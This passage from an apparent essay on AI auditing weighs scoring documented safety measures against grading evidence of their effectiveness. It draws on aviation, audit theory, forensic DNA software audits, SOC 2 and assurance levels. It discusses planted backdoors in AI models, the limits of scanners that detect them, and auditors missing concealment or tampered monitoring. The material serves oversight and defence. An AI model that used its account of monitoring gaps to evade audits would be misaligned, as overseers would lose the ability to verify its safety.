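Aviation's safety record gives the argument some support. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In those two crashes, flight-control software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Rushby had already observed that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. A developer can complete every item on a checklist and still produce software that correctly implements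 flawed requirements.

He was also unsure how much of the good record was due to the guidelines. Investigators study every accident, and later standards reflect what they learn. Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar and change slowly, so a list based on past experience still fits new aircraft. The companies have long experience and a strong safety culture. AI developers would not gain these other advantages by adopting an equally long checklist.

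### What effort reveals when outcomes are noisy

Economics offers another argument for giving credit for documented attempts. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström studied an employer who cannot see an employee's effort, only the result, which also depends on luck. He showed that the employer should use any signal that adds information about effort beyond what the result reveals. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

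Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless. In any year, a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident and a careless one has a 3% chance. If a developer goes a year without an incident, the probability that it is careful rises from 50% to only 50.5%, because nearly all the careless developers had a clean year too. Ten clean years in a row would raise it only to about 55%.

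Now suppose that 90% of careful developers can produce a complete log of their backdoor scans, but only 30% of careless ones can. If this developer produces such a log and has had a single clean year, the probability that it is careful rises to about 75%. The log is much stronger evidence of care than the absence of an incident, even though it doesn't measure harm.

The principle shows that a signal is worth using, but not that it deserves many points. If careless developers could produce the log as often as careful ones, it would carry no information and should earn no points. The principle also concerns only effort, and a developer may put effort into a useless scan. It gives no reason to ignore outcomes, since the employer in Holmström's model uses them as well as the signal.

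### Responsibility and repair

Records are also useful after something has gone wrong. Galdon Clavell writes that the aim of an audit is to confirm that developers and deployers "have taken all necessary measures" to keep a system's impacts in line with law, good practice and society's expectations. She argues that the resulting documentation improves accountability and organisational memory, and that buyers can use audits for due diligence and to compare vendors.

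Several items on her checklist serve this purpose. The auditor looks for the names of the people or institutions that manage each stage of a system's life, for contracts that divide responsibility for personal data, and for a version history that includes the settings used in training. If the bank later discovered a backdoor, its staff could use the version history to find other affected versions, and the contracts could help establish who should have prevented the problem.

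Negligence law works in a somewhat similar way. A court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, so harm alone doesn't prove negligence. This seems fair when outcomes depend heavily on luck, because otherwise a careless but lucky company would look better than a careful but unlucky one. But the court also has to decide whether the precautions were adequate, which it can't do by counting them.

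These are good reasons to keep records and even to require them, but weaker reasons to include them in a safety score, since a system can be easy to investigate and still fail often. An auditor could report accountability separately.

### Scoring from outside, before harm occurs

An auditor who judges safety by outcomes has to wait for someone to be harmed. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of the harms that worry AI researchers could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn from accidents as older industries did. Documents are available earlier and are easy to assess. The twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI scored came to a little over 100 pages, and nobody needed the companies' permission to read them.

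Comparing companies makes it harder for one to claim that a measure is impractical when a competitor has committed to it. Stelling and colleagues also hope that public scores will put pressure on companies that care about their reputation with recruits and regulators. Regulators and investors can use the scores to see where a company's commitments are weak, and a gap shared by every company may point to a subject that needs more research.

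Zach Stein-Perlman defended the scores on his AI Lab Watch site in more modest terms. When he announced a redesign in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were "much better than nothing and much better than any substitute that currently exists", and that more cautious alternatives would leave out a lot of real information. Someone who had worked on the site's design added that the scores helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

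Another commenter called it silly to base a score on guesswork, and reasonably asked what 100%, 50% or 37% actually meant. A rough score can work well as an index that directs readers to the right evidence. A reader who takes 37% as a measurement of safety needs the score to be much more accurate. Whether a rough score is better than nothing also depends on what people would do without it. If the bank's managers would otherwise have run their own tests, a reassuring score could leave them worse off.

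### Regulating how companies manage risk

Regulators have faced the same problem in other industries. They can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or limit the result, such as the amount of pollution. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined another approach, in which the regulator requires companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but lets them choose the means. Their case studies came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

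Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach can work well when companies differ from one another and regulators have difficulty monitoring results. Under those conditions, no single technology suits every company, and limits on results are hard to enforce. Both conditions seem to hold for severe risks from AI. But the approach requires regulators to get involved at several stages of production and decide what counts as good management, which is often ambiguous. An auditor with a fixed list of documents avoids most of that work, and so misses much of what makes the approach effective.

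Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning can change outcomes. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) examines pollution prevention programmes in American states that required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk. Plants under these rules cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This gives the proxy argument some support, but researchers could check the effect only because they had data on the pounds of chemicals released. No comparable data exist for catastrophic AI failures.

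### What the argument needs

Documented attempts are a useful proxy only if developers that make more of them tend to get better results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this when they write that bringing the typical framework up to the best current practice could greatly improve safety, assuming that framework quality correlates with risk reduction.

That assumption is hard to check for the same reason that people want a proxy. A lecture slide by the computer scientist Chris Johnson, *Safety Integrity Levels*, explains that engineers use a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but then they need some way to measure whether the process worked. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, likewise concludes that nobody can evaluate standards for safety-critical software by counting failures, because the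 software should hardly ever fail. He proposes experiments to test the theory that connects confidence that software is free of faults with predictions of its performance.

Researchers can partly escape the circularity by studying failures that are common enough to count or that they create on purpose, such as planted backdoors. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have done too little of this work. They note that even for formal proofs about software, nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

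The records must also be hard to fake. DO-178B requires people independent of the development team to carry out some of its objectives. Engineers who are employed by the companies but approved by the US regulator review the work throughout development. Writing a paragraph in a policy takes much less effort. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. California's SB-53 can penalize empty promises with fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

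Finally, audits shouldn't reward only documented attempts, or developers may work on their records at the expense of safety. In aviation, complete records don't protect a manufacturer from an investigation after a crash. Auditors of AI systems could similarly lower a company's score when incidents or independent tests contradict its documents.

### Estimates without guarantees

The main objection to the proxy argument is that it concludes too quickly that nobody can measure the failure rate from the fact that nobody can guarantee a low one. A guarantee here is a limit on the rate that the auditor can defend with high confidence, while an estimate is her best judgement of the rate, with some indication of its uncertainty. She can often produce an estimate long before she can give a useful guarantee.

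After 300 letters without an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), for the expected success rate when all n trials have succeeded and the observer began with no knowledge. For 300 letters, the expected error rate is 1 in 302, or about 0.33%.

Suppose the bank is also considering a second model, which made 2 errors in 400 letters. Comparing its observed error rate of 0.5% with the first model's upper limit of 1% unfairly favors the second model, because the observed rate is a typical value and the upper limit is a pessimistic one. The same method gives the second model an estimate of 3 in 402, or about 0.75%, so the first model looks better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several such upper limits makes the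 result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. With so few errors, the bank shouldn't be very confident about which model is better, but it has learned something about how both behave.

Littlewood and Strigini objected similarly when people cited their work to support certification without proof. They had never claimed that one numerical limit applied to all systems. What a tester can show depends on the system, the available evidence, the claim and how much confidence she wants in it. They argued that engineers should state these uncertainties as probabilities and design systems to make evidence easier to collect, rather than "retreat into compliance-based schemes" that give people little incentive to learn.

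Defenders of the proxy can reply that many auditors lack the access that estimates require. Stelling and colleagues say they would need internal documents and data on how well safeguards perform to judge the quality of a company's processes. An outsider can query a public model but usually can't test the company's internal monitoring or its security against theft.

The tests also have to represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. Attackers make this harder, because they look for the inputs that a tester left out. Testing a system on three million ordinary letters reveals almost nothing about a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase, and there are theoretical limits on how well any check can detect such a backdoor.

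Someone also has to judge the outputs correctly. Faster computers have made very long tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt is then whether the testing equipment and the method of recognising errors can be trusted. If the bank's reviewers notice only half of the bad letters, the limit after a clean test is 6 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n, so they need twice as many letters to support the same claim.

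This reply is convincing for someone who scores a dozen companies from their published policies. It is much less convincing for the bank's auditor, who can run each model on the kinds of letters the bank sends and count the errors. She should rely on that count for common mistakes, but she may have little evidence about a hidden backdoor except the developer's records.

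## The case against scoring the presence of measures

Critics of presence-based scoring think that giving points for a developer's records will mislead the people who rely on the scores, even if it may seem better than nothing when the bank's auditor has little other evidence about backdoors. Some of the clearest criticism comes from people who do the scoring.

### Poor measures and unpublished ones

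Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can give a company points for describing a badly designed process. For example, a company could set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so high that a dangerous model stays below it and goes on sale. A company can also earn points for committing to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. The SaferAI method can't detect either problem.

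There is a good case for awarding points when a company states a risk threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no stated limit on acceptable risk still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have difficulty examining it. Once the limit is in writing, experts can object that it is too high, and anyone can see if the company later relaxes it. The points then reward a company for exposing itself to criticism, which is worth encouraging. So far, companies have stated little that experts could criticise. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

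A document may also give the wrong impression of what a company does. A company with strong internal practices could score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. SaferAI's scale makes this easy to forget because a score of 90% means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", even though the researchers saw only the company's documents.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. At least six of the twelve are listed on a stock exchange or belong to a listed company, so at least one of the seven must be in that group. Large listed companies usually have internal auditors. A 0% for such a company could mean that its auditors never look at AI risks, or only that nobody mentioned them in the framework.

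Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. A detailed commitment may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard that exposure as part of the accountability frameworks should provide. They therefore read a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable claim about the framework, but as they also point out, outsiders need independent auditing to tell whether a company is careless or just keeps its measures private.

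### Following a policy and achieving its purpose

An independent auditor with access to a developer's logs could confirm that the developer ran every backdoor scan it reported, but this would not show whether the scans made the system safer. Researchers who study organisations use "decoupling" for a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation adopts a rule and doesn't follow it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue that this familiar idea has obscured a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does exactly what its policy requires but the activity contributes little to the policy's purpose.

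An auditor who checks the logs would catch a developer that promises monthly scans and doesn't run them, which is a policy–practice gap. But a developer that runs the scans every month with a scanner that misses most backdoors would pass, despite having a means–ends gap.

Stricter audits could make means–ends gaps more common. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which applies Bromley and Powell's ideas to technology companies, explains that outsiders who demand transparency tend to see an ignored policy as a moral failure. This gives organisations a strong reason to carry out their policies, whether or not the policies do any good. Bromley and Powell expect these gaps particularly where outcomes are hard to measure, which is also where people propose scoring documented attempts.

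They also say that when nobody can see how an activity relates to its goal, organisations that try to monitor and evaluate it develop more complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. At an AI developer, this might mean hiring more people to document tests and fewer to improve them.

Still, it is useful to confirm that a developer carried out a measure it promised. The probability that a developer finds a planted backdoor is the probability that it runs the scan, multiplied by the scan's detection power (the probability that a check finds a fault that is there). If the auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer ran the scan, and the scanner catches 40% of backdoors, the probability of finding the backdoor is 28%. Logs that prove the scan ran would raise this to 40%. Any further improvement has to come from a better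 scanner, and the auditor can't tell from more logs whether the developer has one.

### What auditors are able to check

In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered an explanation of why audits concentrate on things like logs. He traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that these demands were poorly matched to what auditors can do. According to a summary of his account by LSE, the London university where he works, organisations responded by introducing quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable", which tied their idea of good performance to what auditors could inspect. According to Mökander, Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose primary function is to produce comfort.

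In an AI company, the drift might begin with the auditor's choice of evidence. An auditor can easily inspect a test report or a signed approval, but it is much harder to assess whether engineers feel free to say that a model is behaving oddly. Yet Mökander describes the main objective of safety audits as assessing and improving an organisation's safety culture. If only the easily inspected items earn points, staff have a reason to spend more time on them, and the next checklist is likely to contain more of them.

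Huang and colleagues could score only 15 of their 62 controls. They said so, but a reader who sees only the final index could easily mistake it for a measure of the project's whole security.

Power later sought to explain why auditing keeps expanding even though academics and practitioners criticise it. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he accepts that organisations may adopt dubious practices because they confer legitimacy, but says this doesn't explain how the practices take hold. His answer is that keeping an audit trail, the chain of records that an auditor follows, also shapes the habits of the people who keep it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he presents this model as an answer to critics who had questioned the mechanism behind his theory. The model makes the drift more plausible, but it doesn't measure how far any AI company has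 drifted.

Mökander views the same ritual more favourably. He argues that nobody can remove every risk from an AI system, but that systematic audits can promote trust between parties with competing interests because the procedure is regular and transparent. A bank and a developer who disagree about how safe a model is can still agree on which tests took place. But trust helps the bank only if the model is trustworthy. An auditor can resist the drift by choosing her criteria before she knows what records exist, and by listing beside the score any criteria she couldn't assess.

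### Risks that nobody listed

Even a perfect audit of every item covers only the risks that someone thought to include. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed monitor between two and four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies don't explain their choice of areas. Cohere does say that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on them lacks mature methods and clear theories of how harm would occur. But immature research is a reason to be uncertain about a risk, and doesn't show that the risk is small.

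All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified. All twelve also scored 10% or less on using what red teams find to improve their models of how harm could happen. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, so its scores may be out of date.

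These scores come from a checklist, and SaferAI's item on unknown risks exposed a weakness that all the companies share, so checklists can cover more than known dangers. But companies earn credit on that item for describing a search for unknown risks, and a company could describe one at length without being good at finding anything. The weakness also has little effect on a company's total, because compensatory scoring lets other items make up for it. OpenAI had the highest score for risk identification, at 32%, despite scoring almost nothing on unknown risks.

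### Audit washing

Audit washing means using an inadequate audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn that it can happen when developers hire their own auditors, who may cater to their clients' interests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied another possible cause, an audit standard worded so loosely that a weak audit can comply with it.

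They looked at probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to interpret complex DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. An analyst enters data from the crime scene sample, the DNA profile of a suspect, and her own estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA evidence if the suspect did not)

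A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. In March 2025, the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

A laboratory has to test genotyping software before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the relevant standard, ASB 018, in 2020. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results as evidence.

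The researchers found five audit reports in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and the others from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The first author extracted every requirement in the standard that contained the word "shall", chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was ambiguous, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could pass under this approach. The researchers then used the standard and its accompanying factsheet to work out what audits were meant to achieve, and compared this with what the laboratories had done.

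Audits under the standard were meant to provide assurance about the likelihood ratios that reach court, which depend on the analyst as well as the software. But in Palm Beach and Maryland, the testers gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst working on a real case wouldn't know. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some of these mixtures produced false negatives, in which the software failed to link a real contributor to the sample.

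The standard defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require a laboratory to write any down. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the auditors concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The standard also calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To test how much the results vary when the software reanalyses the same input, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's 2021 audit used eight samples with two to five contributors each.

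The most serious gap concerned limits on use. The standard was meant to make each audit establish the kinds of sample for which the software is reliable. Courts have relied on such limits, excluding results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. None of the five audits used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample. One of the New York reports describes false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The other concluded that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain errors, but the auditors hadn't tested this.

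Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to vague wording, undefined terms, and requirements that let laboratories treat related questions separately. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges the number of contributors, but it can do both with very little testing. In some cases, the developers may have done the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, which developed STRmix, submitted the audit's summary and data files.

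This study shows that a laboratory could probably meet the standard without improving its audits, since four of the five reports could pass although their authors never claimed to follow it. Three of those four were written before the standard existed, and the other, New York's from 2021, doesn't mention it. Only Maryland claimed to comply, so the study doesn't show that audit washing took place. The researchers also didn't test whether STRmix is unreliable. An official accreditor might read the requirements more strictly than they did. They estimate that about 100 such reports exist, so five may not be representative. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of evidence.

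The best reply is to write better standards. Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard should specify who does each task, the minimum they must do, and any steps that have to come first. For example, a laboratory would have to state the range of samples it plans to analyse, so that outsiders could check whether the tests covered that range. They also recommend involving people outside the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, who have an interest in finding faults. These changes would make empty compliance harder, but they would also make the standards somewhat less flexible. The checklist would then require more than the presence of measures, which is largely what the critics want.

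### Why a missing measure can reveal more than a documented one

A missing measure may be a bad sign even if a documented one proves little. Suppose half of all models are well protected against backdoors and half are poorly protected. Good protection almost always involves a scan, so 95% of the well-protected models have a record of one. But 60% of the poorly protected models also have a record, because their developers used weak scanners or used good ones badly.

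If the auditor finds a record, the probability that the model is well protected rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If she finds none, it falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. She should therefore change her estimate much more when the record is missing.

To see when this holds in general, let a be the share of well-protected models that have a record and b the share of poorly protected models that have one, with a larger than b. Finding a record multiplies the odds of good protection by a ÷ b, and finding none divides them by (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a). A missing record is therefore the stronger evidence when:

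(1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) > a ÷ b

Multiplying this out gives b − b² > a − a², which simplifies to a + b > 1. If there are equal numbers of well-protected and poorly protected models, then more than half of all models have a record. The asymmetry thus applies to basic measures, which most developers document.

The table shows how the result changes with the share of models that have a record. All the figures are illustrative, and the auditor always starts at 50%.

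| Kind of record | Well-protected models with a record (a) | Poorly protected models with a record (b) | Chance of good protection if there is a record | Chance if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a basic scan | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Any paragraph that mentions scanning | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| A record that developers often keep confidential | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |

Most of the critics' arguments are reasons to think that b is high. Badly designed measures, gaps between means and ends, and loosely worded standards all make it possible for a poorly protected system to have the same documents as a well-protected one. In the second row, a high b makes a record almost worthless as evidence of protection, though a missing record is still a fairly strong warning.

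The argument about unpublished practice is different because unpublished practice lowers a. In the third row, a + b is only 0.7, and the asymmetry disappears. A missing record is now very weak evidence, slightly weaker than a record would be. This could easily happen with protections against model theft, since a company may not want to tell thieves how those protections work. If careless companies published more than careful ones, b would be larger than a, and a record would count against the company.

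A missing record is also weak evidence if the measure doesn't apply to the system, or if the developer has addressed the same risk another way. Jin and colleagues discuss a related problem with New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. The law gives companies so much discretion over whether it covers their software that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is complying.

The argument concerns individual basic measures and doesn't automatically extend to total scores. A company can have a low total because it lacks advanced practices that hardly any company has adopted. When all twelve companies score close to zero on finding new kinds of risk, the scores don't distinguish the more careful companies from the rest, though they may point to a danger the companies share. A high total can also hide a missing basic measure, so an auditor should list basic measures separately.

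If the bank's auditor finds no record of a backdoor scan, she can ask the developer to show her one in confidence. If the developer still has nothing to show her, it can no longer attribute the gap to secrecy.

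## The case for grading how well each measure has been checked

Even if the developer shows the bank's auditor a record of a backdoor scan, the auditor still has to decide how many points it deserves. She could keep the checklist but base the points on the evidence for each measure. A sentence in a policy would earn very few points, while a scanner that had caught most of the backdoors in a realistic test would earn full marks. This would address the critics' main complaint, that a good measure and a useless one can get the same score, and still give some credit to a developer who has just started.

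### A ladder of evidence

The auditor could score each measure from 0, for no evidence at all, up to 4:

| Points | Level | Evidence for a backdoor scan | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documented | A policy that requires a scan before every release | Nobody runs the scan |
| 2 | Carried out | A log with the model version, date and settings of a scan | The developer skips the scan when it is busy |
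| 3 | Operating over a period | Logs for a random sample of the year's releases | The scanner misses most backdoors |
| 4 | Shown to be effective | A test in which outsiders planted backdoors and counted how many the scanner caught | Attackers use a kind of backdoor that the testers didn't try |

A measure earns a level only if it also meets the requirements of every level below it. A scanner that did well in a laboratory gets no extra points if the developer never uses it on its released models.

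For the "operating over a period" level, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. If she picks her sample from the developer's list of scanned models, she will find a scan every time. If she picks 25 releases at random from a long and complete list, she will probably notice frequent lapses but not rare ones. If the developer skipped 10% of its scans, the chance that all 25 releases were scanned is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If it skipped 2%, the chance is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

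Grading the evidence can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer has written policies for all five measures on the auditor's list but no other evidence. Another has three measures operating over a full year and no record of the other two. On a yes-or-no checklist, the first developer gets 100% and the second gets 60%. On the ladder, the first gets 5 points out of 20 (25%) and the second gets 9 (45%). The second developer's total still doesn't show that two measures are missing, a problem with any score that lets strong measures make up for weak ones.

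The auditor has to judge the quality of the evidence separately from the result. A rigorous test showing that the scanner catches 5% of planted backdoors is excellent evidence that the scanner is bad. Awarding 4 points because somebody tested it would be presence-based scoring again, rewarding the existence of a test report instead of a policy. The auditor should decide before the test what catch rate would be good enough, and score a scanner that falls far short no higher than a missing one.

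### Operating as designed

Auditors of information security already separate some of these levels. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security, and sometimes over related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout. It also lists the auditor's tests and their results.

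Suppose a company has a rule that staff lose access to its systems within a day of leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would examine the procedure and confirm that the company had set it up. For a Type 2 report, she would choose a sample from a list of everyone who left during the period and check when each person's access ended.

"Operated effectively" here means that the control did what its designers intended, so a control can pass and still leave a means–ends gap. The company could remove every former employee's access on time and still lose its data to someone who had stolen a current employee's password. A Type 2 report is therefore evidence for the "operating over a period" level, but not evidence that the control reduced harm.

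In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* for audits of companies that build AI models. Under the guidelines, an auditor should obtain records including SOC 2 Type 2 reports and confirm that these reports cover the places where the company trains and runs its models. This check is useful because a company could have a clean report on its billing system and none on its models.

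Other items in the guidelines correspond to different levels of the ladder. For audit policies, the auditor starts by confirming that the policies exist and that senior managers have signed them. For secure development, she obtains an inventory of every model the company built or changed during the period and checks it against the training job logs for omissions. She then confirms that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing before release. For filters on a model's inputs, she checks that the company runs regular red-team exercises, uses the findings to improve the filters, and tracks their effectiveness.

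That last item comes close to the top of the ladder, but the Cloud Security Alliance sets no minimum for the filters' performance. An auditor could confirm that a company tracks the share of attacks its filter blocks even if that share is 30%. The guidelines are stricter about repairs. When a company says it has fixed a fault in a model, the auditor must verify that someone retested the model, under attack where relevant.

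### Deciding what counts as effective

Two indicators can set the missing minimum for protection. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a system would be without protection, and a control indicator measures how well the protection works. The minimum level of protection rises with the level of danger.

As an invented example, suppose a developer is worried that criminals will use its model to break into websites. With the filter switched off, the model succeeds in 20% of attempts on a test site. This is the risk indicator, r. The control indicator, c, is the share of malicious requests that the filter blocks. The developer has decided to accept a success rate of no more than 0.5% with the filter on. If the model does equally well on the requests that get past the filter, then:

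r × (1 − c) ≤ 0.005

c ≥ 1 − 0.005 ÷ r

If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, the filter has to block at least 97.5% of malicious requests. If a new version succeeds in 60% of attempts, the minimum rises to about 99.2%. A filter that blocks 98% would then be good enough for the old model but too weak for the new one, yet a checklist that gave points for having a filter would give both models the same points.

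The calculation assumes a 20% success rate among the requests that get past the filter. The actual rate could be well above that, because people who know how to get past a filter may also be better at using the model to break into websites. The auditor should also ask whether the 0.5% limit is low enough, since the developer chose it.

When a system relies on several measures, the auditor also needs to know whether they are enough together. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The filter's block rate might support one of these, and the auditor could then see what else would have to be true for the system to be safe.

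### Checking a company against its own plan

Companies that publish safety frameworks have already written down many of the measures an auditor might want to check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outside reviewers assess whether a company is following its framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it would keep risks under control. A company could pass a compliance review by following a weak framework. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

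Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and descriptions of how the company carries out its policies. For operational evidence, the reviewer interviews staff, sits in on meetings and watches people work. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests. Each tier provides stronger evidence than the one before but carries a greater risk of leaking confidential information. Employees may also hold back in interviews if they fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing.

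The reviewer also has to turn the framework's commitments into something she can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release. They break this goal into five controls, including appointing two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of them and answers yes or no for each. These answers are much more reliable than an impression of the whole framework, but she could answer yes for all five even if the safety case was badly out of date.

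A maturity scale gives the reviewer more than two possible answers. Homewood and colleagues sketch one for a company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1 of 5, the company makes few forecasts or none. At level 3, it makes them consistently and its managers use them. At level 5, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the accuracy herself, for instance with a Brier score:

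Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

At level 5, the reviewer finds out whether the forecasts were right. But companies that use such scales often aim for level 3, since not every process needs to be at the highest level. A company can reach level 3 by forecasting regularly, even if its forecasts are bad.

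### Four levels of assurance

All of these methods depend on how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI company should state its assurance level, a grade for how much access and verification stands behind the auditor's conclusion. They define four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4:

| Level | Access | Evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
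|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red teaming and interviews with key staff, over weeks or a few months | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
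| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Repeats of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming and checks that the tested model is the one in use, over several months or more | The auditor reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
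| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring and accounts of computing use, over several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything the company has, including its hardware, for several independent teams | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections, without a break | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it may be trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

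The levels grade confidence, not safety. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels also apply to a whole audit, whereas the evidence ladder applies to one measure, and a high rating on one doesn't guarantee a high rating on the other. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor could learn a good deal about a filter's effectiveness by attacking it directly, but would know much less about whether the company uses the same filter on its other models.

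Brundage and colleagues worry especially about this kind of gap. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product while a riskier internal model runs with weaker controls. A company might pass an audit of its public service but store the model where thieves can reach it, and a stolen copy would have none of the service's filters. Small changes to a system's settings can also make a correct finding outdated within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse when something important changes. Checklist points could expire in the same way.

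They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, mostly for practical reasons. By frontier AI they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-1 is the highest level AI auditors have achieved so far, in a few early assessments. The auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust, and some other industries wouldn't call the result an audit, but it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

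Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group might consist of companies that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best. A mistaken audit of such a company could do more damage, so it is worth spending more to avoid one. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can detect carelessness, selective reporting of good test results and some broken promises. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

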